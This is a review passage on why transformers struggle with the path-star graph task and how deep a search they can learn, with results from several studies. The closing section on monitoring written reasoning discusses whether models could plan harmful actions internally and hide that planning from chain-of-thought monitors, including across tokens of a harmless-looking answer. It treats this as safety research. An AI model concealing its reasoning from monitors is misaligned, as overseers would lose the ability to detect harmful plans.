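Bachmann and Nagarajan tested no large model, which is the most important limit they acknowledge. GPT-2 Large was five years old when the study appeared and small by the standards of 2024. Pretraining on text did not help it under standard training, but it had not been trained to reason in writing as later models have, so its failure does not establish how those models would behave. Other researchers have since tested much larger models.

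The training data were also deliberately narrow. Each model was trained on graphs of only one shape, so it had no shorter arms to learn from. The experiments therefore show that teacher-forcing can fail when every example is as hard as the full task. They do not test how well it works when the data include easier versions of the problem, as a large collection of ordinary text might.

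## Small changes to the task that make it learnable

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on a fixed set of graphs of one size, with the edges fully shuffled and the query at the end. If one of these details caused the models to fail, the failure would be weaker evidence about next-token training in general. Frydenlund tested this in two studies. In 2024 he found no setting in which a decoder-only transformer could learn the task with fully shuffled edges. Decoder-only transformers, the type used in GPT-2 and most later language models, let each token use only the tokens before it. In 2025 he got such models to learn the task on small graphs, in most cases with ordinary teacher-forcing.

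### Edge order, query position and model type

The 2024 study covered graphs with two to five arms of five nodes each. As in his replication, Frydenlund made 11 runs for each number of arms. He counted a run as a success if the model got at least 95% of the test arms right.

He first made the edge list easier to read by keeping each arm in one piece and shuffling only the order of the arms. The earlier example might then begin:

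```
4 9 | 9 1 | 1 3 | 4 8 | 8 2 | 2 7 | ...
```

With the query at the end, every run succeeded on two arms, but 4 of 11 succeeded on three arms, 1 of 11 on four arms, and 1 of 11 on five. Moving the query to the front gave the model the goal before it processed the edges, and all 44 runs succeeded.

These successes required little lookahead. In the list above, 8 appears four tokens before 7, and the distance is the same on every arm, so a model can find the goal and count back. On arms of five nodes, the distance is seven tokens. Frydenlund later called this a trivial solution and dropped the format. With fully shuffled edges, moving the query to the front did not help, and all 44 runs failed.

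Frydenlund also tried repeating each graph within a batch with a different goal. In a random training set, almost every graph appears with only one goal, so a model can fit the answers from accidental features of the graph and ignore the goal. With the added copies, the model could no longer predict the answer from the graph alone. When each arm was in one piece and the query came last, one extra copy raised the success rate on four arms from 1 in 11 to 10 in 11. When the edges were fully shuffled, the extra copy stopped decoder-only models from overfitting on three or more arms, but they still never learned the task.

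Other kinds of transformer did better. An encoder–decoder model processes the whole prompt at once, with every token able to use every other, and then writes the answer from left to right under teacher-forcing. An encoder-only model drops the left-to-right restriction in the answer as well. In training, it predicts randomly hidden answer nodes from the prompt and the nodes still visible. In the test, it fills in the whole arm. On fully shuffled edges, the success rates (in percent) were:

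| Model | Extra copies of each graph | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder–decoder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder–decoder | 1 | 9 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only | 1 | 100 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| Encoder-only, more layers | 0 | 100 | 55 | 73 | 18 |
| Encoder-only, more layers | 1 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

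Only the larger encoder-only model with repeated graphs solved the task consistently, in 43 of 44 runs. Its training hides some of the earlier nodes, so this result does not show what ordinary next-token training can do. The encoder–decoder model's few successes are more relevant to the Clever Hans argument, because that model had every correct earlier node in its input during training and could use the cheat throughout. It still learned the task in 1 of 11 runs on graphs with two arms and 3 of 11 on graphs with three. Frydenlund concluded that teacher-forcing is a problem specifically when combined with a left-to-right model.

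He could not fully explain why the encoder-only model did best. A model with the same training but separate encoders for the prompt and the answer succeeded in only 7 of 11 runs on graphs with two arms and 1 of 11 on graphs with three. He suggests that the encoder-only model may first write the goal into the last answer position, then use the goal there while processing the graph.

### A solution that a decoder-only transformer can represent

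The decoder-only model had failed at the task, so Frydenlund used RASP to determine whether such a network could solve it at all. RASP is a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. One matches tokens against each other and copies information between them, as attention does, and others transform each token separately. A program can't loop indefinitely, because each attention operation takes up a layer. A working RASP program therefore proves that some transformer with enough layers can do the same computation.

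If every token can use information from every other token, a simple program can carry the name of each arm's last node back along the arm, one edge at a time. This takes a number of layers proportional to l. A faster program doubles the distance covered in each round, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of l.

A decoder-only transformer can move information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and this makes the program more complicated. Take the original shuffled list, with the query moved to the front:

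```
/ 4 7 = 5 10 | 2 7 | 4 9 | 1 3 | 8 2 | 4 5 | 10 6 | 4 8 | 9 1 |
```

For each arm, the program records the first node and the furthest node reached so far. The record for the arm through 8 begins at the edge "4 8". The next two edges on that arm, "8 2" and "2 7", are earlier in the list, so the program can look back from "4 8" and change the furthest node to 2 and then to 7. The record now links the goal, 7, to the first node, 8.

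On the arm through 9, the second edge, "9 1", comes after "4 9", so the program can't reach it by looking back from "4 9". Instead, it moves the record to "9 1" by looking back to "4 9", copying the first node, 9, and setting the furthest node to 1. It can then look back to "1 3" and complete the arm. A decoder-only model needs both rules because the shuffle determines which one applies at each step.

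The program proves that a suitable set of weights exists, but gradient descent still has to find them from the training examples. In the 2024 experiments, it never found them for a decoder-only model on shuffled edges. Based on these programs, adding layers should help, but it made only the encoder-only model more reliable. The programs also use the same number of layers regardless of the number of arms, so they can't explain why success usually fell as Frydenlund added arms.

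### Changes that let decoder-only models learn

In his 2025 study, Frydenlund trained small decoder-only models with eight layers, or nine when he added a loss for future tokens. He put the query first, generated new graphs throughout training and used only as many labels as the graph had nodes. He made five runs for each graph shape, each on 100 million graphs. Without further changes, all 40 runs failed, and in 39 of them the model learned the cheat and guessed the first node.

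He then tried a series of changes, most of them separately. The table shows how many of 20 runs succeeded, combining his results for two, three, four and five arms. A dash means that he did not run all four arm counts.

| Change | l = 5 | l = 7 | l = 9 | l = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Edges of each arm listed in order | 18 | 8 | – | – |
| Some answer nodes hidden in training | 18 | 9 | 2 | – |
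| Future nodes ranked | 19 | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Scratchpad with the arm in any order | 20 | 18 | 7 | – |
| Scratchpad with the arm sorted by label | 20 | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| Training on split trees | 20 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Goal sampled along the arm | 16 | 12 | – | – |
| Arm lengths mixed, from 2 up to l | 20 | 4 | 3 | – |

**Edge order.** In this version, "4 8" always comes before "8 2", and "8 2" before "2 7", but edges from other arms can come between them. The model therefore needs only one of the two rules in the RASP program, and it can no longer find the first node by counting back a fixed distance. The 18 successes at l = 5 show that part of the difficulty comes from processing a shuffled list from left to right. Frydenlund used fully shuffled edges for the other changes in the table.

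**Hidden nodes.** This change replaces some of the correct answer nodes in the training input with a blank token. Other runs used random nodes, or a mixture of both, with broadly similar results. When a node is hidden, the model can't use it to look up the next one, so it has to trace part of the arm instead, as in teacherless training. Unlike teacherless training, this method hides only some of the answer and keeps ordinary teacher-forcing, with noise added to the input.

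**Ranked future nodes.** At each position, an additional loss trains the model to score the next node of the answer above the one after it, and so on to the goal. Before the model writes 8, for instance, its scores should put 8 above 2, 2 above 7, and all three above the nodes on other arms. For two nodes j and k, where j should rank higher, the loss is

max(0, 1 − (sⱼ − sₖ))

where s is a node's score, so the loss disappears once j leads by at least 1. The model can still use the cheat for its ordinary next-token predictions, but it also has to place 2 and 7 before it has seen 8. This was the most successful method on long arms. Strictly speaking, it goes beyond next-token prediction, as Frydenlund acknowledges.

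One change is to sample the goal, so that the query can name any node on the arm after the start. The model still has to write the whole arm. If the query in the example names 2 instead of 7, the model needs only one backward step to find 8. Training on arms of different lengths also gives the model shorter searches. Varying only the number of arms does not shorten the search, and all 15 runs that did this failed.

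In the mixed-length experiments, Frydenlund also mixed the lengths in the test, which makes success easier to reach. With equal numbers of arms of each length from two to nine nodes, a model could reach the 95% mark with only 60% accuracy on the nine-node arms. The three successes in that column are therefore weak evidence about nine-node arms.

In a split tree, side branches leave the route to the goal at some nodes. The model has to write the side branch first, then return to the fork and continue towards the goal. At each fork, it must work out which branch contains the goal, which is a shorter version of the original problem. The Clever Hans shortcut fails at the end of a side branch because the next node is not linked to the last one the model wrote. Trees made up 90% of the training examples, and the test used only path-star graphs.

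After direct training failed, the models learned to solve path-star graphs by training mostly on trees. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* similarly reports that models trained on next-token prediction were stuck at 50% on two-arm star graphs but started to learn on binary trees.

Less restricted trees, in which a node could have more than two children, worked poorly. Where several branches led away from the goal, Frydenlund trained the model to give them equal probability. He suspects this taught the model to spread its probability evenly over a node's neighbours, as a failing model does with the neighbours of the start.

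### Tracing an arm is the hard part

A scratchpad is text that a model writes before its answer. Writing the arm in reverse on the scratchpad makes the task trivial, so Frydenlund tested less direct scratchpads. In one version, the model could list the nodes of the correct arm in any order. Reverse order would have turned the task into a series of lookups, but no model learned to use it. In another, the model listed the nodes in order of their labels. Nodes that are adjacent in this list are often not adjacent in the graph, so the model has to trace the arm over more than one edge at a time. Both versions worked on short arms.

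The most informative scratchpad mostly failed. In it, the model wrote the first and last node of every arm, in an order set by the labels. Sorted by first node, the scratchpad for the worked example would be:

```
5 6   8 7   9 3
```

With this list, the model would only have to find the pair that contains the goal, 7. Frydenlund tried four versions, putting either the first or the last node at the start of each pair and sorting the pairs by either node. Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded, all on graphs with two arms.

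The models did learn parts of the task. With the pairs sorted by first node, they found all the first nodes, which are linked to the start, and put them in the right order. They could also tell which nodes were at the ends of arms, but they could not match each first node to the end of its arm. On graphs with four arms, they guessed the first match with accuracy 1/4, the second with 1/3 and the third with 1/2, and got the last by elimination.

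Given node 5, the model using this scratchpad only had to follow the one route to node 6, without choosing an arm, yet it still guessed. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm rather than planning, and questions whether a task with no real choice between alternatives is a planning problem.

The experiment supports his point about reconstruction, but whether the task involves planning depends partly on how planning is defined. Tracing an arm internally still counts as lookahead in Bachmann and Nagarajan's sense. The result also fits their account of why the first node is hard to learn by itself, since here too the model gets feedback only on the end result of several lookups. More labels of this kind did not solve the problem. All runs on four-arm graphs failed, even though these graphs give three uncertain matches where the original task gives one uncertain node.

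### Too much supervision

Frydenlund calls the underlying problem "adulteration", meaning that extra supervision spoils the useful supervision already there. He counts everything the task's designer gives the model as supervision, including the prompt, the revealed answer nodes, and the targets. These interact badly on the path-star task because the revealed nodes and the edge list together make the cheat possible.

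He argues that the model loses subtask decomposition. The problem of finding the first node on a long arm contains the same problem on shorter arms. A model that gets feedback on the short versions can learn one backward step and then extend it. Under standard training, every arm has the same length and the model uses the cheat to predict all the later nodes, so it only gets feedback on the full search.

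This differs from the original account mainly in that repairing the training does not require blocking the cheat. Unlike teacherless training, sampled goals and mixed arm lengths leave every correct earlier node visible. The cheat therefore still works on all nodes after the first, but the model learns to find the first node as well. In one experiment with ordered edges, successful models seemed to keep using the cheat for the later nodes. The results suggest that the cheat is harmless when the model has another source of short problems, although Frydenlund leaves open whether shortcuts ever do active harm.

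Frydenlund's stronger claim, that subtask decomposition is necessary, goes beyond his evidence. Listing each arm's edges in order doesn't break the task into shorter problems or remove the cheat, yet 18 of 20 runs succeeded on arms of five nodes. The encoder–decoder model's few successes in 2024 also came without such subtasks. Decomposition may be necessary for decoder-only models on fully shuffled edges, since it can explain every change that helped in that setting. But Frydenlund says he has shown this only empirically and can't explain why it would be true.

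He had earlier conjectured that the task is hard because the answer is sensitive to the goal. Changing the goal changes every node in the answer after the start, and transformers have trouble learning highly sensitive functions such as parity, the extreme case.

In 2024, Frydenlund tested the conjecture by training the larger encoder-only model with the whole answer hidden. If sensitivity were the cause, this should have been much harder than training with some nodes visible, because visible nodes give the model other clues to the arm. But 39 of 44 runs succeeded, compared with 43 before, and the only difference was on graphs with five arms. In 2025, he put several nodes from the correct arm in the query, so that the answer no longer depended on one token. This helped on small graphs, but putting in a single node sampled from the arm worked better, even though it left the sensitivity unchanged.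 Frydenlund does not rule out the conjecture, because the extra nodes may also have added noise.

### Fixed and fresh training data

Training on a fixed dataset led to overfitting in Frydenlund's 2024 study, as in the original experiments. In some runs, the training loss kept falling after about 20 passes through the data while the loss on new graphs rose. Frydenlund tried a lower learning rate, larger batches and a standard penalty on large weights, but none of these stopped the overfitting.

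The fresh graphs in Frydenlund's 2025 study were not enough to make the standard task learnable, but they may have helped other changes work. When he used sampled goals with his new settings, 16 of 20 runs succeeded on arms of five nodes. He then went back to a fixed set of one million graphs, labels from a pool of 100 and the query at the end, while keeping the number of graph presentations at 100 million. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. He suggests this explains why sampled goals didn't help when Hu and colleagues tried them on the original task. A single run of such an experiment would probably have failed.

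This comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh data, because he also changed the label pool and the position of the query. The smaller label pool may matter a good deal. For two arms of five nodes, his formula gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations of labels and goals with 100 labels, but only 725,760 with nine. In 100 million examples, each of these 725,760 combinations would appear well over 100 times on average, though with the edges in different orders. Success on that shape is therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned a general method. Several of the changes also worked with three arms, where there are about 19 billion combinations, too many for the training data to cover.

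*Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) argues that repeating a smaller dataset, rather than always using fresh data, can speed up learning on other synthetic tasks, including modular addition.

### How much of the original claim survives

Frydenlund argues from his results that the claim against next-token prediction, and the conjecture that the failure extends to harder tasks, are "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". His results do refute the idea that a decoder-only model can't learn to solve path-star graphs through teacher-forcing, but not the narrower claim that teacher-forcing can fail on a simple task even when the test graphs resemble the training graphs. His own 40 failures under standard training, all with fresh data, are some of the best evidence for that narrower claim.

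Frydenlund's analysis also supports Nagarajan's point in the *FAQ* that next-token training can waste supervision already in the data. With sampled goals or mixed lengths, the model can still use the cheat to predict every node after the first, so each graph provides only one useful target. He compares this to training a language model on a single token from each text, and suggests that it may explain why the two methods had limited success. Ranking future nodes provides several useful targets from the same arm, and it worked much better on long arms. The two researchers therefore largely agree about what happens on the path-star task, and disagree mainly about how much it matters elsewhere.

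Frydenlund expects the problem to arise in symbolic tasks where each token follows directly from the one before. His example is teaching a model to count by showing it consecutive numbers, which it can continue without learning to count anything. He thinks the effect on large language models is small but could grow as developers train them on more reasoning tasks of this kind. He did not test stories or other natural text, so both the broader conjecture and his doubts about it remain untested.

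None of his methods scaled well, which also makes the results less reassuring. Ranking, the best of them, succeeded in every run with two or three arms of 12 nodes but in none with five arms. The limited training budget may explain some of this, since all five failed runs had risen above chance. Other cases showed no sign of progress. For example, when some answer nodes were hidden, no run on four or five arms of nine nodes rose clearly above chance. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found similar limits on more varied graphs.

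Frydenlund replies that he does not need large graphs to refute a claim about small ones. This is correct, but he also concludes that the problem will be weaker or absent in complex tasks. Success on small graphs with specially designed training is weak evidence for that. He advises against using the path-star task to compare new planning methods, because a method may succeed or fail on it for reasons that have little to do with planning.

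## How deep a lookahead models can learn, from small transformers to GPT-5.4

Frydenlund's changes made the path-star task learnable mainly when the arms were short. Two other studies measured how far ahead a transformer can learn to look before it produces any output. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a small network on a mixture of easy and hard graphs, and it learned to search 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues trained each of their models on path-star graphs of a single size. Their small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, and the best language models they fine-tuned reached five.

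Both studies measure depth in edges, so the depth of a path-star graph here is l − 1. That is 3 for the worked example and 4 for the shortest arms in the 2024 experiments. A model that traces an arm back from the goal needs one fewer lookup than the depth, because it can stop at the first node after the start.

### Training on a mixture of depths

Saparov and colleagues used a wider class of graphs, in which branches can fork and rejoin but the edges never form a loop. The model received the shuffled edges, a start node and a goal node, and had to output a single token, the next node on a path to the goal. It never saw part of a correct answer, so it could not use the Clever Hans cheat.

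They rated each graph by its lookahead, the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. If the goal is eight steps away but every wrong branch ends after three, a model can rule them out in three steps. On a path-star graph all arms are equally long, so the lookahead equals the depth.

Randomly generated graphs were poor training data. With 41 nodes, their lookahead is nearly always one or two and almost never exceeds six. A model trained on such graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of five, even though its training data contained some examples with that lookahead.

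Saparov and colleagues therefore designed what they call the balanced distribution. For each graph, they chose a lookahead uniformly at random and built a chain of that length from the start to the goal. They then attached one or more wrong branches at least as long as the chain. In such a graph, only the start has no edge leading into it, and a model could exploit clues like that. To prevent this, they added a chain leading into the start and extra nodes with random connections, wherever there was room.

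The network had six layers and followed the design of GPT-2, except that every token could attend to every other token, as in Frydenlund's encoder-only models. It trained on 883 million freshly generated graphs. On new graphs, its accuracy was nearly perfect at every lookahead up to 20, the largest that fits into 41 nodes. It did equally well on random graphs and path-star graphs.

The hardest balanced graphs are almost the same as those in the 2024 experiments. A graph with a lookahead of 20 needs a start node and two chains of 20 nodes each, 41 in total. That leaves no room for other nodes, so the graph is a path-star graph with two arms. On two-arm graphs one step shallower, all three models that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained in the standard way scored about 50%.

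A second network, trained on path-star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms, did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on random ones. Saparov and colleagues also rewrote the edges as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and asked models for the next step in a proof. The models learned this version in much the same way.

### The algorithm inside the network

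Saparov and colleagues then worked out how the trained network found its answers. For each of 2,000 graphs, they changed one attention weight at a time, to zero or to a large value, and checked whether the score of the network's answer fell. A drop showed where the network moved information that mattered to the answer. Next they altered individual node labels and positions in the input to find out what information each of these transfers depended on, and used the results to reconstruct the computation behind each answer.

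They found that the network uses a method they call path-merging. For every node, the network records which other nodes it can reach from there, and each layer merges records that overlap. In the worked example, edges lead from 8 to 2 and from 2 to 7. Merging the two records shows that 8 leads to 7, the goal, so 8 is the correct neighbour of the start. On a longer arm, each additional merge can double the distance. Five doublings would cover 32 steps, so six layers are more than enough for a lookahead of 20.

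Frydenlund's faster RASP program relies on the same doubling, and Bachmann and Nagarajan had conceded that such a parallel solution could make the task tractable. In Saparov and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent found one. Their analysis found path-merging behind almost all of the trained network's answers and did not find it in an untrained network. They say the network may also use other rules on some graphs.

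The network's merges were often smaller than they could have been. It had layers to spare, so nothing in training pushed it to double the distance with every merge. This may explain why a network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14 but nothing beyond. A network can learn the right general method but only learn to carry it out about as far as its training requires.

### Larger graphs

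Saparov and colleagues kept the network at eight layers, trained it on 236 million balanced graphs and repeated each experiment with 14 random starting points. They counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution. As they raised the maximum number of nodes in the graphs, the share of successful runs fell to almost zero.

Larger networks did not solve this. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, their loss plateaued sooner, but their size had no clear effect on how long they then took to find the full solution. Decoder-only models had similar trouble with larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, though they acknowledge that a much larger network might behave differently. All the networks they tested are tiny by the standards of language models.

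They also let models write out the search. In one version, the model produced a depth-first search step by step, following a branch until it ended and then going back to try another. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but learning took longer on larger graphs. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall. The paper's statement that written search does not remove the difficulty therefore refers, at least for depth-first search, to this slower learning rather than to a graph size at which learning stopped.

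### Training at a single depth

With a mixture of depths, a model can first learn to look one step ahead on shallow graphs, then use that step to solve slightly deeper ones. Xu and colleagues removed this help by training each model on path-star graphs with one depth and one number of arms. The only targets were the first node and an end marker.

This design, like Bachmann and Nagarajan's run on the first node alone, tests whether a model can learn the indecipherable token when the cheat is unavailable. Their run used a depth of 4, and the model guessed. Xu and colleagues started at a depth of 3 and increased it until a model failed. Their results therefore show how hard it is to learn the first node from a single label, but not how much the cheat impairs learning when the whole arm is the target.

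To compare graphs with different numbers of arms, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

Guessing an arm gives a skill of 0, and perfect accuracy gives 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.40 with two arms and 0.67 with ten.

A model passes a depth if it beats guessing on at least one of five graph shapes, which have 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 arms. Its score on that shape must be high enough that guessing would do as well at most 1 time in 100,000. With 100 test graphs, a model needs 72 correct answers on two-arm graphs, or 26 on ten-arm graphs. With 2,048 test graphs, about 55% accuracy is enough on two-arm graphs, so a model can pass a depth while still getting many answers wrong.

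The small transformer had eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, and Xu and colleagues trained it from scratch. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and four models from Alibaba's Qwen family, in which the number before "B" gives the parameters in billions. The table shows the greatest depth that each model passed after training:

| Model | Training graphs per shape | Greatest depth | Arms on which it succeeded at that depth |
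|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

In these runs, learning was all or nothing. Every success in the last column has a skill of at least 0.96, and every model was guessing one step deeper. Going from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps of depth. Scale helped more with the number of arms, since the small transformer failed on ten arms even at a depth of 3, while all the language models solved that shape.

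Graph size does not explain the failures. GPT-4o failed on graphs with two arms of depth 6, which have 13 nodes including the start, but succeeded on graphs with ten arms of depth 3, which have 31.

Making the small transformer bigger did not help either. Xu and colleagues tried up to 32 layers, eight attention heads and four times the width, changing one of these at a time. No version got past a depth of 3, and some did worse at that depth than the original model.

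The exact ceilings are less certain than they appear in the table. Qwen 3-8B solved graphs of depth 4 with ten arms but not with two, and GPT-4o solved graphs of depth 5 with five arms but not with four. These gaps have no obvious explanation. Frydenlund found that identical training can succeed or fail depending on the random starting point, and Xu and colleagues give a single score for each graph shape. Repeated runs might therefore fill some of the gaps or move a ceiling by a step.

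### GPT-5.4 without written reasoning

OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it through prompts alone. They turned off its reasoning setting so that it had to answer without intermediate text, and showed it three solved examples of the same shape before each question. GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect at depths 3 and 4, but its average skill fell to 0.82 at depth 5 and 0.63 at depth 6. It was still above chance at depth 7 but not at depth 8.

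Seven steps is therefore the last depth at which GPT-5.4 had any detectable ability, while five steps is the depth at which the fine-tuned models had near-perfect accuracy on some shapes. By that standard, GPT-5.4 reached only four steps, although it had no training on the task beyond three examples.

Without the examples, GPT-5.4 officially passed at a depth of 5 and narrowly failed at 6, where its score on ten arms equals 25 correct answers out of 100, one short of the threshold. Converting its skill scores on all five shapes back into answers gives about 207 correct out of 500, compared with about 138 for guessing, so a test that combined the shapes would have put GPT-5.4 clearly above chance at a depth of 6. The same calculation for the fine-tuned GPT-4o at that depth gives about 132, so that model did no better than guessing.

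Xu and colleagues treat seven as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could learn through fine-tuning, because fine-tuning matched or beat prompting in the other models they tested. This inference is reasonable, but GPT-5.4's actual limit remains unknown.

### Two stages of learning

The learning curves have two stages. First, the model learns to name some neighbour of the start node, and its accuracy on new graphs rises to 1/d. Then accuracy either jumps to nearly 100% or stays at 1/d for the rest of training. In the runs where accuracy stays at 1/d, the small transformer's loss on the training graphs keeps falling while its loss on new graphs rises, so it is memorising the training graphs.

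Adding more arms slows the first stage. With ten arms, the small transformer never finished that stage and scored slightly below chance. Longer arms instead stop the model in the second stage. The fine-tuned language models failed only in the second stage, which suggests they could read the graph well enough but did not find a way to trace an arm.

The abrupt jump fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that the loss on the first node does not fall when a search is only partly correct. If getting one of two lookups right improved the model's predictions, the rise would probably be more gradual. The jump is weaker evidence for their estimate that search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Testing that estimate would require measuring how long models take to succeed at several depths, and the small transformer succeeded at only one.

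### Attention along the correct arm

To find out what the small transformer had learned, Xu and colleagues examined its attention weights, which determine how much information one token takes from each of the others. The model predicts its answer from the last token of the prompt, so they calculated what share of that token's attention to the edge list went to edges on the correct arm. If attention were spread evenly, this share would be 1/d.

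The share was almost exactly 1/d in the runs that failed at a depth of 4, and well above that in the successful runs with three or more arms. With four or five arms, the earlier layers attended to the goal and later layers attended to edges progressively closer to the start, as one would expect if the model worked backward from the goal one lookup at a time.

With two arms, the share stayed at about 1/2 even though the model had solved the task. Xu and colleagues suggest that it followed one arm forward and chose the other if the first did not end at the goal. They did not test this explanation.

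This is weaker evidence than the analysis of path-merging, because Xu and colleagues observed the attention weights without changing them to see whether the answer changed. The two studies also suggest somewhat different methods: one traces a single arm, and the other merges paths from all nodes at once. The network design could explain this difference. In a decoder-only model with the query at the end, the edge tokens cannot use the goal because it comes after them, so a search that starts from the goal can run only at the last few tokens.

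### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Xu and colleagues distinguish between discovering a strategy and executing it. A model discovers a strategy when training produces weights that carry out the right computation, and executes it when it uses those weights to answer a new problem. A model that fails at a given depth may lack the capacity for the computation, or training may not have produced weights that perform it.

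The best evidence that the depth limit for learning a search differs from the limit for executing one comes from tests at untrained depths. The researchers took the version of each language model trained on the hardest graph shape it could solve and tested it on graphs with depths from 3 to 10. Qwen 3-32B, trained only at a depth of 5, stayed above chance up to a depth of 8. Language models trained directly at depths of 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing. The network could therefore execute a search, at least some of the time, at depths where training did not discover one. The paper gives 8 as the overall limit, although it also describes GPT-4o as reaching four steps past its training depth, which would make the limit 9.

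Many of the wrong answers on deeper graphs were nodes on the correct arm but too close to the goal, such as 2 instead of 8 in the worked example. These errors made up 95% of the mistakes of Qwen 2.5-7B, which was trained at a depth of 3 and did not generalise even to 4. This model may have learned to take exactly two steps back from the goal, which finds the first node at a depth of 3 but stops one node short at 4. Models trained at a depth of 4 or 5 must have learned something more flexible, because they also solved the shallower graphs.

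As a control, Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search from the goal to the first node before stopping. All the language models learned this in about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even at a depth of 20. The small transformer also solved most graph shapes, including some with a depth of 20, but failed completely on a few with five or ten arms.

The written version is essentially the reversed task from 2024, with one lookup for each node. It provides a target for every step and lets the model store its progress in the text, which makes both discovery and execution easier. We therefore can't tell from this version alone which of the two was the obstacle in the unwritten version.

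In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues first trained the small transformer to write the whole backward search, then removed the written nodes from the target one at a time, starting with the goal, until only the first node was left. The same 1.6-million-parameter network then solved two-arm graphs up to a depth of 6 without writing any steps, whereas it had failed at a depth of 4 when trained directly. Its size was therefore not the obstacle on those graphs. With three or more arms, however, the method did not get it past a depth of 3, so the network's limits may matter more there.

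The distinction is also less clear for the pretrained models, which had some ability to look ahead before fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o had a skill of between 0.57 and 0.77 at a depth of 3, and three examples in the prompt raised its skill to as much as 0.60 at a depth of 4. Fine-tuning on 100 graphs then brought it to near-perfect accuracy on most shapes at a depth of 5. Fine-tuning probably made an existing ability reliable and extended it by a step or so, rather than teaching the model to search, because the small transformer needed far more than 100 graphs to reach a depth of 3.

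### How far the results agree

Xu and colleagues present their small transformer as a counterexample to the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears when depth is measured the same way in both studies. The small transformer succeeded only at a depth of 3, while Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms had a depth of 4. At that depth, the small transformer also failed, as did a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters. The models that succeeded at a depth of 4 were newer and much larger than any in the 2024 study.

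Training on a mixture of depths explains much of the remaining gap with Saparov and colleagues' results. Nagarajan expects mixed lengths to make the task learnable, and cites an earlier study in which transformers learned to compose steps when the number of steps varied across the training data. In this respect, near-perfect search at 20 steps supports both his account and Frydenlund's explanation in terms of subtasks.

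The experiments differed in more than depth. In the network that searched 20 steps ahead, each token could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and the network trained on many times more graphs, all of them new. Frydenlund notes that Saparov and colleagues never tried decoder-only models on path-star graphs. His own mixed-length runs with such models mostly failed beyond a depth of 4. Mixing depths clearly helps, but none of these studies varied the mix while holding the network, the data and the graphs fixed.

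GPT-5.4's success on shallow graphs does not refute the 2024 paper. Nagarajan explains in the *FAQ* that his claim concerns what next-token training would teach a model that lacks the skill. A prompt with three examples can't test this because it draws on abilities GPT-5.4 already has, and the model's pretraining may have included path-finding with the steps written out.

By the same reasoning, GPT-5.4's failure at a depth of 8 does not support Nagarajan's claim either. Fine-tuning comes closer to the situation he describes, but the small transformer trained from scratch is the only model in the study that certainly had no relevant skill before training.

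### Monitoring written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can check this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. The check is of little use if the model can do the same planning internally and leave it out of the text. Xu and colleagues conclude that if internal planning is limited to a few steps, a model that needs a longer plan has to write it down, where a monitor can read it.

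In the main text, the paper makes this conditional on similar limits applying to other kinds of reasoning. An appendix goes further, calling written-out reasoning "a fundamental necessity" for complex tasks. The evidence supports only the conditional version. Real problems often offer hints along the way that a path-star graph lacks, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such hints might let a model get around the bottleneck. They also acknowledge that they could not fine-tune the strongest models, and that the cost of training GPT-4o limited them to small amounts of data.

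A more basic difficulty is that the lowest ceilings in the study concern what a model can discover in training, while monitoring depends on what a finished model can execute internally, however it learned to do so. Xu and colleagues chose the least helpful training they could, with a single depth and no intermediate targets. Ordinary training data contain problems of many depths, and a six-layer network trained on such a mixture learned to search 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues' own results also include a model that executes a search at depths it could not learn directly.

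The prompting results for GPT-5.4 are more relevant to monitoring because they measure what a finished model can do in one forward pass. But they cover only one unfamiliar puzzle, and only the planning that goes into a single token. A model that writes a long, harmless-looking answer makes a new pass for every token and could in principle continue its planning from one pass to the next.

### Later models

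Xu and colleagues argue that the ceiling might extend beyond planning, citing earlier studies in which language models had trouble combining two facts without written reasoning. Newer models have largely overcome that difficulty. One question in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* requires adding uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts without written reasoning. Anthropic's older Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also got it right every time if the prompt contained ten examples or repeated the question.

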